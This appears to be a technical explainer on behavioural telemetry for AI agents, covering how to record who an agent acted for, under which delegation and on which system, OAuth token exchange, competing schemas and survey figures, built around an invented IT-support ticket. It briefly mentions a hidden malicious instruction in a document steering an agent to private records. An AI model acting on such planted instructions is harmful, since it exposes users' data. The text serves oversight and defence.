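# Behavioural telemetry for AI agents: recording who acted for whom, and telling policy refusals from model degradation

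## What behavioural telemetry records that traces and infrastructure metrics do not

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out through other software. The model receives a request in ordinary language and a list of tools, which are functions the program can run, such as searching a database, sending a message or opening a file. The model picks a tool, the program runs it and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model writes a final answer or something stops it early. Conventional business software follows a path that a programmer set in advance, but as Mishra and Sharad (2026) point out in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, an agent given the same request twice may use different tools, backtrack after a failure, or start other agents to do part of the work.

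Behavioural telemetry records what an AI agent did or declined to do, for whom, on which system and with what outcome. Companies that run agents usually already keep traces and infrastructure metrics. Both are useful, but they were first developed to find out whether software is running and where it is slow.

### Logs, metrics, spans and traces

Telemetry is data that a running system emits about itself for others to collect and analyse. OpenTelemetry, the open-source project behind a widely used set of telemetry formats, explains the main types in its *Observability primer*. A log is a timestamped message from software, such as a record that a request for a web page began at 13:26. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as an error rate or the load on a processor. A span records the name, timing and some attributes of one unit of work. Linked spans form a trace, which follows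 a single request through all the services that handle it.

Infrastructure metrics measure the health of machines and services, and operators watch them on dashboards. The primer illustrates their limits with a web shop that can be up 100% of the time and still fail to add the black shoes a customer clicked on to the cart. Agents are prone to this kind of failure. A practitioners' article from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), based on months of running agents, reports that they rarely crash the way ordinary programs do. They get stuck in loops or produce plausible but subtly wrong output while the service stays up and responds quickly.

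Developers have therefore extended the trace to cover agents. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents for IT operations. Its developers can use the traces to find which model call, tool call or routing decision produced a wrong answer. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, each agent run, model call and tool call becomes a span. The AWS guidance page *AGENTPERF01-BP02 Implement comprehensive performance telemetry* groups these spans into one trace per request and response, and groups the traces into one session per conversation. The span for a model call records the model's name, the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) and a finish reason, a short label for why the model stopped producing text.

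### A ticket that every service handled successfully

Suppose a company runs an IT-support agent. It handles routine tickets, such as password resets, and security tickets, such as reports of suspicious sign-ins. It works with a ticketing system, a staff directory and a log store that holds sign-in records from the company's applications. (The company and the figures below are invented.)

One morning Maria, who works in payroll, opens a ticket. She is in Leeds but has received an alert about a sign-in from Lisbon, and she wants to know who has been using her account. The agent reads the ticket, finds Maria in the directory and searches the log store for her sign-ins over the past seven days, then over the past thirty. Both searches return an empty list. The agent writes "I'm not able to help with this request" on the ticket and ends its run. The ticket stays open until Maria telephones in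 the afternoon.

The infrastructure dashboard showed that all the services were up, latency was normal, and every request returned status 200, the HTTP code for success. These readings were accurate, but they made Maria's ticket look the same as a password reset that worked.

The model trace shows a good deal more:

| Span | Duration | Status | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent run | 13.9 s | OK | IT-support agent, session number |
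| Tool call: read ticket | 0.3 s | OK | 1 ticket |
| Tool call: directory lookup | 0.2 s | OK | 1 person |
| Tool call: log search, 7 days | 0.9 s | OK | 0 results |
| Tool call: log search, 30 days | 1.1 s | OK | 0 results |
| Tool call: comment on ticket | 0.4 s | OK | 1 comment |
| Model calls (six in all) | 10.8 s | OK | Model name, token counts; last finish reason "stop" |

A developer can tell from this that nothing was slow, that the agent searched twice and found nothing, and that the model ended its own text. If the company stores prompts and replies, she can also read the sentence Maria received. That may be enough to debug the agent's code, but the security team has to work out what happened to a report of a possible break-in, and some of the information it needs is missing.

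Behavioural telemetry needs to record who asked for the agent's searches. The trace has a session number, and the log store's own log names the service account that ran the searches, which the support agent shares with two other automations. Maria's name appears only in the text of the ticket, where anybody can type any name. Letting the agent sign in as Maria would make matters worse. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) lists using a person's credential among the common workarounds that destroy attribution, because no later log can separate the agent's actions from that person's own.

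An agent's identity does not establish which authority it is acting under, because it can hold several grants of authority at once. Say the head of security has also told this agent to review payroll sign-ins every week. A search of Maria's records could belong to that standing instruction or to her ticket, and the two may carry different rights. Mishra and Sharad call each such grant a delegation, and they prove that ordinary logs and traces can be identical even when actions are assigned to delegations in incompatible ways. A trace links each step to the step that caused it, but steps with the same cause can rely on different permissions, and causally unrelated steps can rely on the same one.

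Behavioural telemetry also records the system on which the action took effect. The trace contains the tool name "log search", but the log store holds records from a dozen applications, and the trace does not show which of them the search covered.

Finally, the table above fits three different explanations of why the agent stopped. The finish reason "stop" means only that the model reached the end of its output. The model may have classed a search through someone's sign-ins as surveillance and declined to continue. An access rule in the log store may have hidden the rows, so that the search returned an empty list as a success. Or there may have been no rule involved, and a new version of the model gives up after two empty searches where the old version would have tried Maria's other user name.

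The trace format does not cause these gaps, since OpenTelemetry can carry whatever extra data a developer attaches, as Mishra and Sharad acknowledge. AWS tells its customers to emit task success and failure themselves because the standard tooling may not capture them. But an extra field helps only if people have agreed who may fill it in, what it means in every system that receives it, and what a blank means. If they have not agreed what a blank means, an investigator cannot tell an action that nobody delegated from one whose delegation record went missing.

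### What counts as behavioural telemetry

Behavioural telemetry records who asked, under what authority the agent acted, on which system, and why it stopped, so that a reader does not have to reconstruct these facts from the conversation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers most of this under traceable identity, which it describes as the need to establish "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation". Recording why the agent stopped is a further requirement, and it matters most when the agent did nothing.

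For Maria's ticket, the record would show that the IT-support agent, acting for Maria on the basis of her ticket, searched the log store for payroll sign-ins, and that an access rule there withheld them. (In this example, a security administrator added the rule on Monday to keep automations away from payroll data.) An engineer who reads the record can pass the ticket to a colleague with the right access within a minute or so, without reading the prompt or guessing at the cause.

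Mishra and Sharad state that their version of this record attributes actions but does not infer intent. If a malicious instruction hidden in a document had led the agent to Maria's records, the action would still appear under the delegation the agent held at the time. The investigator could see from the record what the agent accessed, but she would have to find out why by other means.

### Policy refusal and degradation

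A policy refusal is a step that an agent system does not carry out because a model, filter or access rule classes it, rightly or wrongly, as forbidden. The rule may belong to the model's developer, the company running the agent or the owner of the system the agent tried to use.

Degradation is a decline in an agent system's ability to complete permitted tasks of unchanged difficulty. A new model version, an edited prompt or a broken tool may cause it.

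Maria's ticket ended in a policy refusal, but the agent's words alone would not have shown that. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm not able to" as direct signs of refusal, and topic evasion and tangential activity as indirect ones. These signs are worth searching for, but a model may also write "I'm not able to" when its search tool is broken, and an agent that drifts off the subject may have lost track of the task. A company that counts such phrases will therefore count some policy refusals and some degradation together. A policy refusal may need no remedy, or a change to a rule, whereas degradation calls for a repair or a return to the previous version.

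### How common the gap is

The largest recent survey comes from Splunk, a maker of monitoring software owned by Cisco. According to Cisco's *Splunk State of Observability 2026* (2026), the October press release on the results, researchers at Oxford Economics questioned 2,050 IT-operations and engineering professionals in ten countries and sixteen industries during February and March 2026. Monitoring AI was a priority for their organisation, 87% said, but 56% said they could not measure things like the quality of a language model's responses. Visibility into hallucinations (answers a model has made up) was important to 85%, and 58% claimed to be effective at it. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about half said their tools were not built to monitor AI.

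Cisco's release gives these percentages without the questions behind them, and the wording changes when others report them. Pogorelec writes that more than half of respondents cannot measure whether agents diagnose outages correctly, while the release refers to response quality across AI workloads, which is a different shortcoming. Neither is about attribution. A team could score every answer its agent gives and still not know on whose authority the agent searched the log store.

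Two smaller surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, come closer. *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) is based on 285 responses from IT and security professionals, collected in September and October 2025. Only 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or system across all environments. A second survey, with 228 responses from January 2026, is the source of the figure in the headline *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The headline omits the word "very". The full report, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), states that 68% could not "very clearly" tell the actions of agents from those of people, so the 68% includes anyone who chose a milder answer. In the same sample, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's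 actions back to its context or initiator.

The 28% and 69% figures can both be right because they come from different samples and different questions. The lower figure requires reliable tracing in every environment, while the higher one includes 44% who only "somewhat" agreed. The other 25% agreed strongly, which is close to the result of the stricter question. Many companies can probably trace some actions some of the time, and perhaps a quarter would claim to do it dependably. Baron also reports a plausible cause of unreliable tracing: 43% of organisations run agents under shared service accounts and 31% under a human user's identity, with some using several arrangements.

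Each of these surveys had a sponsor with something to sell. Splunk sells observability tools, and its report's download page, *State of Observability 2026* (2026), presents observability as the way leading teams regain predictability. The identity companies Strata and Aembit each financed one of the two Cloud Security Alliance surveys above and helped write the questionnaire. Even a random sample of 228 would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points, and none of the releases describes random sampling. Surveys like these can show that practitioners report a problem and which parts of it they report more often. They are weak evidence of how many companies have the problem, and they cannot show that a sponsor's product would solve it.

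A company's confidence in its view of its agents is also a poor substitute for checking the records. In a Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey of 418 professionals, financed by Token Security, 68% had high confidence in their view of their agents, while 82% had in the past year discovered agents they did not know about. The Alliance treats the second figure as contradicting the first. It may, although a company needs some visibility to discover an unknown agent.

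In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, an opinion article that Tech Policy Press published in July, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) make the stronger claim that infrastructure for monitoring agents at the scale of current deployment "doesn't exist yet in any mature form". They give reasons but no count. In their example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients, logging every model call and tool call would cost too much to store and process, and the data is held by several parties who do not share it. The claim is too sweeping if it covers tracing inside one platform, since AWS already generates traces automatically for agents on its own runtime. It holds up better for a request that crosses company or product boundaries. Srikumar and Nguyen also want a common format for agent traces. The examples they give of its contents (the model called, the tools invoked, the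 data accessed) do not include Maria or the reason her ticket stalled, though they do not present these as a full list.

Part of the trouble is organisational. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports that 38% of respondents to the Splunk survey work in organisations that haven't clearly defined who is accountable for monitoring AI, and that 42% said their main obstacle was that another team was responsible for it. The IT-support agent fits that pattern, because the infrastructure team owns the dashboard, the agent's developers own the trace, and the security team owns the log store and the rule that hid Maria's sign-ins.

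## What each record has to contain

Behavioural telemetry puts the facts about each attempted action into one record, with the same fields whichever tool the agent used. Without these records, an investigator trying to find out why Maria's ticket stalled would have to ask three teams for their data and work out which entries belong together. Each of the agent's five tool calls on the ticket gets its own record. An action that a rule stopped gets one too, because otherwise it would look as if the agent had never tried it.

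### The fields

| Field | What it holds | Question that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent type, version and instance | The kind of agent, its release and the running copy | Is the fault in one copy, one release or every agent of this kind? |
| Model requested and model that answered | The model the agent asked for and the one that produced the reply | Did a different model do the work? |
| Principal | The person or service on whose authority the agent acted | For whom did the agent do this? |
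| Session | One continuous run or conversation of the agent | What did the agent do just before and after? |
| Delegation | The grant of authority the agent relied on, and any earlier grant it came from | What permitted this action, and what else did agents do under the same permission? |
| Target system and resource | The application, database or service on which the action took effect, and the item inside it | Whose data did the agent try to reach, and who looks after it? |
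| Action | A verb from a short shared list | Did the agent look at something or change it? |
| Outcome code | A fixed label for how the step ended and which component ended it | Did the action happen, and if not, what stopped it? |
| Time | When the action started and ended | Did it come before or after some other event? |
| Prompt, tool and policy versions | The editions in force at that moment | What had changed since the last time this worked? |

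The agent's type, version and instance together identify the actor. The type alone, such as "IT-support agent", would not show whether a fault lies in one copy or in a whole release. Suppose the company runs four copies of the support agent and tickets begin to stall. If all the stalled tickets come from one copy, an engineer can restart it. If they come from every copy on the new release and none on the old one, she should go back to the old release.

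The record needs separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, because the two can differ. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes a design in which software asks for a capability, such as summarising a case, and a control layer picks a model or agent to supply it. The layer can choose by cost, speed or location, and can switch to a fallback if the first answer fails a check. The paper reports no test results, but any company that routes requests this way can have the same mismatch. If a smaller model takes over and the answers get worse, a developer who sees only the requested model may look for a fault in the prompt instead.

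When an agent handles one ticket and stops, the delegation has a single session. But the head of security's standing instruction to review payroll sign-ins is one delegation that produces a new session every week. Mishra and Sharad give further reasons not to use a session number in place of a delegation. A retry may open a new session, agents that divide up a job may each have their own, and a session number does not show that one grant of authority came from another. The principal and the delegation should both come from a verified source, such as Maria's login to the ticketing system, not from the text of the ticket.

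The component that ended the step should supply the outcome code. In Maria's case, only the log store could report that a rule had withheld the rows. The code should not include a diagnosis. *AgentOps Failure Observability*, an IETF draft from July 2026, defines separate records for events and diagnoses, and distinguishes the origin of a fault from the symptoms that spread from it. Labelling a single search "model degraded" would be a guess, because one stalled ticket cannot establish a decline in performance.

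Every system has to record time on the same clock. In summer, a ticketing system in Leeds that logs local time runs an hour ahead of a log store that uses UTC, the international reference time. An investigator who overlooked this could get the order of a search and a rule change wrong.

The version fields are easy to leave out, because people can change a prompt, a tool or a rule without releasing a new version of the agent. Monday's payroll rule, for example, stopped Maria's search without any change to the agent. Tool versions matter even when the tool itself works as before, because the model reads a written description of each tool before choosing one, and an edit to that description can change what the agent does.

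In Mishra and Sharad's design, the agent's tool calls pass through a gateway. When nobody can supply a value for the delegation, the gateway marks it as "unbound" or "unknown" instead of leaving it blank. The same practice would suit every field in the table.

### Three published schemas

Mishra and Sharad, who work at Splunk, have published a schema (a list of fields with rules for filling them in) with seven required fields and sixteen optional ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) include a sample audit entry for an agent that reads a configuration file in *Clawed and Dangerous*, their review of 50 papers on agent security and related engineering. They offer the entry as an illustration and warn against treating it as ready for use, so they do not sort its fields into required and optional.

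The third schema, *Agent Runtime Telemetry System* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is more ambitious and sets out what any telemetry system for agents must, should or may collect. Wang, Liu and colleagues submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is a working draft, not a standard, and expires on 7 January 2027.

| Field | Mishra and Sharad | Chen and colleagues (sample entry) | Wang and colleagues |
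|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Name required, instance optional, no version | Version | Identifier required |
| Model | None | One model name | Identifier required, version recommended |
| Principal | Required | User | None (customer organisation only) |
| Session | Only through the optional agent instance | Yes | Recommended |
| Delegation | Required, earlier grant optional | Capability token | None |
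| Target system | Tool family required | Tool server | Tool name recommended |
| Resource | Optional | Within the tool's parameters | Within the tool's parameters |
| Action | Shared verb required | Tool name | Tool name |
| Outcome | Optional: success, failure or unknown | Status, plus a separate policy decision | Status required |
| Time | Required | Yes | Start and end required |
| Prompt, tool and policy versions | None | Policy version | Tool version recommended |

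Mishra and Sharad designed their schema to reconstruct what agents did under a given authority. A security team could use it to list everything the support agent did for Maria, but not to check whether tickets began to stall when the company changed models, because the schema has no field for the model, the prompt or the agent's release. A company could put these in the schema's free-form labels. The resource field is also optional, which is odd because one of the main uses they give for the schema is to list every resource that agents touched under a delegation. With only the required fields, an investigator would learn that an agent had read something in Google Docs, but not which document.

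The draft by Wang and colleagues has the opposite gap. It covers models, retries, timing and cost in detail, but its closest equivalent to a principal is a tenant, meaning a customer organisation that shares the software with others. For Maria's ticket, the tenant would be her employer. Toruk's (2026) platform for watching and stopping agents, *BekchiAI*, has much the same limitation. It has event types for tool calls, denials and outcomes, but Toruk doesn't list the person the agent acted for among their contents.

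The IETF draft is also inconsistent about whether a tool's parameters and results must be recorded. One chapter requires it and a later one only recommends it, so two companies could both claim to follow the draft and still hold different records.

Of the three, Chen and colleagues' entry comes closest to the full list. Its main weakness is the capability token, a short-lived permit for particular operations. In their sample manifest, which declares what a tool may do, a token lasts an hour and covers up to 100 calls, though it can be renewed. Such a token shows what permitted one search, but the head of security's standing instruction would probably need a new token every week, and the entry has no obvious way to link them.

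A company that wants to answer all the questions in the first table would have to combine the schemas and add to them. None of the three has a field for the prompt version, or separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered.

### A shared vocabulary for actions

The ticketing system, the staff directory and the log store come from different makers and use different names for their operations. The same operation may be called "get" in one, "lookup" in another and "query" in the third. Someone who wants to know whether the agent changed anything while working on Maria's ticket would have to learn all three sets of names.

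Mishra and Sharad translate each operation into a verb from a common list. The list contains at least read, write, share and invoke, where "invoke" means starting something that then runs, such as a scheduled job. Fixed rules map the operation's name and the type of resource to a verb, without using the content. Operations called "get" or "download" become reads, "edit" and "commit" become writes, and "addMember" and "createLink" become shares. The investigator can then search for every write under Maria's delegation, whichever product it happened in.

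They estimate that a question spanning several systems takes six to nine steps of joining and translating with ordinary logs, and one or two with their schema. They counted the steps in query plans they wrote themselves and did not time analysts at work. Some of the saving comes from the delegation field rather than the verbs.

Four verbs leave a lot out. Mishra and Sharad describe an agent that a user has asked to summarise fourth-quarter sales. It reads the sales spreadsheet, which is part of the job, and later reads a table of employees' pay, which is not. Both actions are reads, distinguished only by the resource's type and sensitivity label, which are optional fields. The schema also has no standard field for quantity, so reading one person's directory entry looks the same as copying the whole directory. Chen and colleagues' record includes the size of the output in bytes, which would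 help tell these apart.

Translating operations by name can also produce mistakes. Mishra and Sharad's rules translate "setPermission" as a share, but in many products the same operation can also remove access, for which the rules have a separate verb, "revoke". A count of shares would then include some removals of access.

Adding more verbs creates a different problem, because a query can leave some of them out. The longer list in their appendix has twelve, including "search" and "delete", and one of their example records uses "search" for a search of a customer database. Their sample query for everything a delegation touched would miss that record because it matches only reads, writes, shares and invocations. A company can avoid this by storing two verbs, a broad one for queries across systems (a search counts as a read) and a narrower one for detail, along with the tool's own name for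 the operation.

Some actions fit more than one verb, so there needs to be a rule for which one to record. In Mishra and Sharad's examples, creating a document is a write and posting a message to a channel is a share. The agent's comment on Maria's ticket is arguably both, since it changes the ticket and sends Maria a message. Either verb would work, as long as everyone who maps a ticketing tool's actions to verbs makes the same choice.

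### Content, hashes or metadata

Besides recording these fields, a company has to decide how much to keep of what Maria wrote, what the agent searched for and what the searches returned.

Storing the content helps an investigator most, because she can read the model's reply, see whether a hidden instruction in a document misled the agent, and repeat the step. Wang and colleagues' draft requires the inputs and outputs of each step and recommends masking sensitive parts. But storing the content makes the telemetry a second copy of the company's private data, which the payroll rule would not protect. If the agent had searched on the Friday before the rule existed, a full record would have copied Maria's sign-ins into a store that the developers can probably read.

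Chen and colleagues suggest storing hashes of a tool's inputs and outputs instead. A hash is a short string that software computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same string, and in practice any change gives a different one. An investigator who has a document can use the hash to check whether it is the one the agent read, but she cannot recover a missing document from its hash. If the hidden value is a user name, someone with the staff list can hash every name on it and look for a match, unless the company mixes a secret key into the calculation. Two search results that differ only in a timestamp produce unrelated hashes, so the hashes do not show how similar the results are. Chen and colleagues' own entry also includes the file's path in plain text and a sentence about what the agent was doing.

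The third choice is to keep only metadata, meaning the fields in the first table, without prompts or results. Mishra and Sharad take this approach. In their small test deployment, a record took up 588 bytes, compared with 341 for the fields an ordinary log would hold. At that size, a million actions a day would take up about 0.6 gigabytes. The investigator then can't see what the model wrote or what led it to act. Metadata can still reveal private information. In one of their examples, the resource's address contains the search term, which in Maria's case could be her name. Mishra and Sharad allow for redacting the address field.

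A company can combine these options. Metadata is small enough to keep for every action, and it records who acted, for whom and where. The company can add hashes where it may later need to prove what an agent saw. It can keep content in a separate store with tighter access and put a reference number in the main record. Debugging requires content far more often than attribution does, so people investigating an agent's authority rarely need to open that store.

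### A complete record, and two incomplete ones

Here is the record for the agent's second search on Maria's ticket, with invented values:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Record number | 20931 |
| Time | Wednesday 16 September 2026, 08:42:07.3 to 08:42:08.4 UTC |
| Agent | IT-support agent, version 2.4, instance 3 |
| Model requested | Model A |
| Model that answered | Model A, release of 2 September |
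| Principal | Maria, employee 5120 |
| Session | 88213 |
| Delegation | D-317, from ticket 60412; no earlier grant |
| Target system | Company log store |
| Resource | Payroll sign-in records for employee 5120, past 30 days; restricted |
| Action | Read (narrower verb: search) |
| Outcome code | Withheld by an access rule in the target system; 0 rows returned |
| Versions | Prompt 41; log-search tool 1.8; access policy 12 |
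| Content | Not stored; hashes of the query and the result |

An investigator can see from this that a rule stopped the search and that the agent got the model it had requested. If she looks up access policy 12, she finds that it came into force on Monday. She can also search for records with the same policy version and outcome code to find other tickets the rule has stalled.

If the record omits the principal, the resource field still shows that the agent searched Maria's sign-ins, but not whether Maria asked it to. The request could have come from her manager, which might be a privacy matter, or from the weekly security review. The investigator can try to find out from delegation D-317, if the ticket still exists and shows who opened it.

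If the Lisbon alert is real, the loss is greater, because someone else has been using Maria's account and may have instructed agents in her name. The security team needs a list of everything that any agent did on her authority, under any delegation, and it cannot get one without the principal field. Mishra and Sharad give a similar case, in which an insider splits a theft across eleven delegations. Ten each cover reading one sensitive document, and the last covers sharing the documents outside the company. Each delegation looks minor by itself, but the insider's identity as principal connects them.

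A record might include the principal but omit the target system, and with it the resource, since a resource identifier usually has meaning only inside its own system. That record would show that the agent tried to read something for Maria and that an access rule somewhere withheld it. The tool version identifies the tool as log search, but that tool covers a dozen applications, so the investigator cannot tell whether the rule hid payroll, email or sales records. She therefore does not know which administrator to ask or which colleague has the access to finish the ticket. The administrator who wrote Monday's rule also can no longer list the agents that have tried to read payroll data.

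## How to tie an action to the person or service it was done for

The log store can only record the identity an agent presents to it. Attribution therefore starts with the agent's credential, meaning the password, key or token it signs in with. Maria's support agent uses a service account it shares with two other automations. The company could instead have let the agent use Maria's own login, or issued it a token that names both Maria and the agent.

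### What the target system's log contains

Each arrangement would leave a different entry in the log store's own log for the agent's second search. (The entries are made up for this example.)

| Credential | Identity in the log | What an investigator can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's own login | User: employee 5120 | Someone or something using Maria's account ran the search |
| Shared service account | User: automation-02 | One of three automations ran the search, for somebody |
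| Token naming both | Subject: employee 5120; actor: IT-support agent | The support agent ran the search for Maria |

Using Maria's login would be the worst choice for this ticket, because the log would mix the agent's searches with her own actions and perhaps an intruder's. *OAuth's On-Behalf-Of flow for AI agents* (2026), a blog post by the sign-in software vendor WorkOS, points out that a script or a thief with a stolen session would leave the same trail.

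The credential also affects which rules apply. If the agent had signed in as Maria, the log store could not have told it apart from her and might have returned the rows that Monday's rule withheld. In that case Maria would have got her answer, but the rule would not restrict any agent that uses a person's login.

A shared service account at least separates software from people, but an investigator who finds "automation-02" in the log still has to compare the time of the search with the records of three automations to find out which one ran it. Giving the support agent its own account would remove that step, but the log still wouldn't show that the agent was acting for Maria. If the agent handled forty tickets in a morning, the searches it ran for forty people would all be logged under its name.

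### How token exchange puts two names in one credential

In January 2020, the IETF published *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for issuing a token that names both Maria and the agent. It extends OAuth, a widely used system for giving one application limited access to another, and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the agent gets a token that identifies only Maria, so the log store treats the agent as Maria. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that the agent is acting for her.

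For Maria's ticket, the exchange could go like this:

1. Maria logs in to the ticketing system, which passes on a token that identifies her (the subject token).
2. The support agent has a token of its own (the actor token).
3. Before searching, the agent's software sends both tokens to the authorization server, the service that issues the company's credentials. It names the log store as the place where it wants to use the new token, and asks for permission to read sign-in records.
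4. The server validates both tokens. Maria's token may contain an entry called "may_act", which identifies a party allowed to act for her, and the server can check the agent against it.
5. The server issues a new token, which the agent presents to the log store.

The new token consists of labelled statements called claims:

| Claim | Value for Maria's ticket | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| sub (subject) | Employee 5120 | On whose behalf the agent acts |
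| act (actor) | IT-support agent | Who is acting |
| aud (audience) | Company log store | Where the token works |
| scope | Read sign-in records | What the token permits |
| exp (expiry) | 09:40 UTC | When the token stops working |

The log can still end up with only one name after this exchange. The actor token is optional. If a developer sends only Maria's token, delegation is impossible, and any token the server issues for her will let the agent impersonate her. Even if the developer sends both tokens, the server's policy determines whether the token it issues contains both names. Jones and colleagues define what the token contains but not what the log store records, so a log store could check the actor claim and then log only the subject. The simplest way to confirm that both names are logged is to make a test request and read the log entry.

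If Maria's ticket waits in a queue overnight, her original token will probably expire before the agent gets to it. For such cases, the server can issue a refresh token, which lets the software get new access while the user is away. However, the exchange does not tie the new token closely to the old ones. If the security team cancels Maria's tokens because of the Lisbon sign-in, the agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass the cancellation on.

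The support agent may hand part of the job to another agent, such as one that specialises in log analysis. The actor claim can then contain an earlier actor claim, so that the token identifies the analysis agent as the current actor and the support agent as the previous one. The log store must base its access decision only on the token's main claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are included for information, which is useful to an investigator.

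### Standards work since 2025

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the 2020 standard permits nested actors but sets no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the chain from one exchange to the next. One authorization server could keep the support agent's name while another drops it. Their IETF draft proposes six variants, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose.

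*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing standards have no consistent way to represent a delegated actor across different kinds of token, or to classify the type of actor. A log could therefore contain two names without showing that one belongs to an AI agent.

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and many lapse. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposed naming the specific agent when an application asks for the user's consent. The draft expired in February 2026, and the IETF lists it as inactive. WorkOS's post from two months later describes what looks like the same proposal but presents it as new. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) tries to combine several OAuth extensions, including evidence of the user's consent and delegation over several steps.

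*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), has got further. It describes how to apply existing standards to agents instead of inventing new protocols, and its six editors work at companies that include AWS, OpenAI and Okta. The reasoning, as Stride and Richer (2026) record it in *WIMSE Interim*, the minutes of a June meeting, is that AI agents are software, so nobody has to start from scratch, and that identity has to be settled before anyone can reason about permissions. The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has since adopted the draft and continues it under a new name. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the draft, which is still some way from becoming a standard.

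The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In a February concept paper for NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to handle authority when an agent acts on someone's behalf, and how to tie the agent's actions to a human authorisation. They list OAuth among the standards they may apply. The initial project excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it would cover Maria's case but not an outside supplier's agent trying to search the company's logs.

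Galluzzo (2026), one of the paper's authors, said in the conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. In a post based on the comments, NIST says many of the problems have troubled identity management for decades. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper used "AI". The page has a summary of the comments and a resource hub, but NIST has not yet published its planned practical guide.

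For now, a company can use the 2020 standard inside its own systems, where it controls the authorization server and can set its own rules for chains.

### Two tickets with the same two names

A token that names Maria and the support agent still doesn't show which request from her account the agent was working on. Suppose the intruder uses her account to file a second ticket at 08:40, asking for the home addresses of the payroll staff. The agent works on both tickets at once, and every log entry has the same subject and actor. The security team can't use those fields to tell which directory lookups were for the intruder's ticket.

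Mishra and Sharad argue that ordinary logs and traces are not enough to answer questions like this. They consider telemetry that consists of a set of events, the causal links between them, and each event's own attributes, such as the actor, tool, resource and time. If none of the attributes records the delegation, at least two different assignments of events to delegations produce exactly the same telemetry, so nobody can recover the true assignment from the telemetry alone.

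If a log doesn't depend on which delegation each event is assigned to, nobody can recover the assignment from the log. With at least two events and two delegations, there is more than one way to divide the events so that neither delegation is empty, and each way fits the same log. For six events, there are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 such assignments. Mishra and Sharad represent this with a function that takes the events, links, attributes, delegations and assignment as inputs, and returns only the events, links and attributes.

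They illustrate the proposition with six events from an agent that holds two delegations at the same time. It uses Drive for files, Slack for messages and Confluence for shared pages:

| Event | Action | Trace | By trace | By tool | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a file in Drive | A | D1 | D1 | D1 |
| 2 | Read messages in Slack | B | D2 | D2 | D1 |
| 3 | Read another file in Drive | A | D1 | D1 | D2 |
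| 4 | Read a page in Confluence | B | D2 | D2 | D2 |
| 5 | Post a message in Slack | B | D2 | D2 | D1 |
| 6 | Write a file in Drive | A | D1 | D1 | D2 |

Mishra and Sharad's example, as printed, does not show any ambiguity, because its two supposedly conflicting assignments are identical. One gives the first delegation everything in trace A and the other gives it everything done in Drive, but the events in trace A are exactly the events in Drive.

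The last column of the table shows an easy way to repair the example. For one delegation, the agent reads a file and some messages and posts a summary to Slack. For the other, it reads a file and a page and writes a document. Both jobs are plausible, and the log would look the same. The repair requires each trace to mix two delegations, which can happen when an agent works on several requests in one run.

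A later example in the same paper works as intended. An agent reads two documents, searches a Slack channel, posts a draft summary there and writes a report. Each of the five actions has its own trace. Grouping them by time gives one job, by tool gives two, and by trace gives five.

The proposition is correct, but it follows almost immediately from its main assumption that the telemetry contains no information about delegations. Real logs often contain some. If the token's subject is in the log, an investigator can rule out every assignment that puts one of Maria's searches under the head of security's standing instruction. If only one delegation was active that morning, the investigator can't confuse it with another. The result matters most when one person has given the same agent several overlapping jobs, as with Maria's two tickets. It doesn't show how often an investigator who guesses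 from times and traces would be wrong, which would take an experiment to measure.

### Delegation numbers and parent links

The remedy is to give each delegation a number when it begins and attach that number to every action taken under it. The two tickets would have the numbers D-317 and D-318, and the security team could list everything the agent did under D-318.

A session number is no substitute, because retries and helper agents can spread one request over several sessions. One session can also cover more than one request, as it would if the support agent picked up both Maria's ticket and the intruder's in a single run.

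The log-analysis agent should not get all of the support agent's authority. It needs a narrower grant, say D-319, that only allows it to read sign-in records. A flat list of delegation numbers would not connect this grant to Maria's ticket, so the record for D-319 names D-317 as its parent. If the analysis agent starts another agent under D-320, the record for D-320 names D-319 as its parent. A query for D-317 and its descendants then returns the work of all the agents, even if they ran on different systems and their traces never connected.

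Sharma and Shah require that a delegated scope never exceed the scope of its parent. The parent link also lets a reviewer check this by comparing D-319's permissions with D-317's. The nested actor claims in a token do not support this check because they list the earlier actors but not the grants those actors held.

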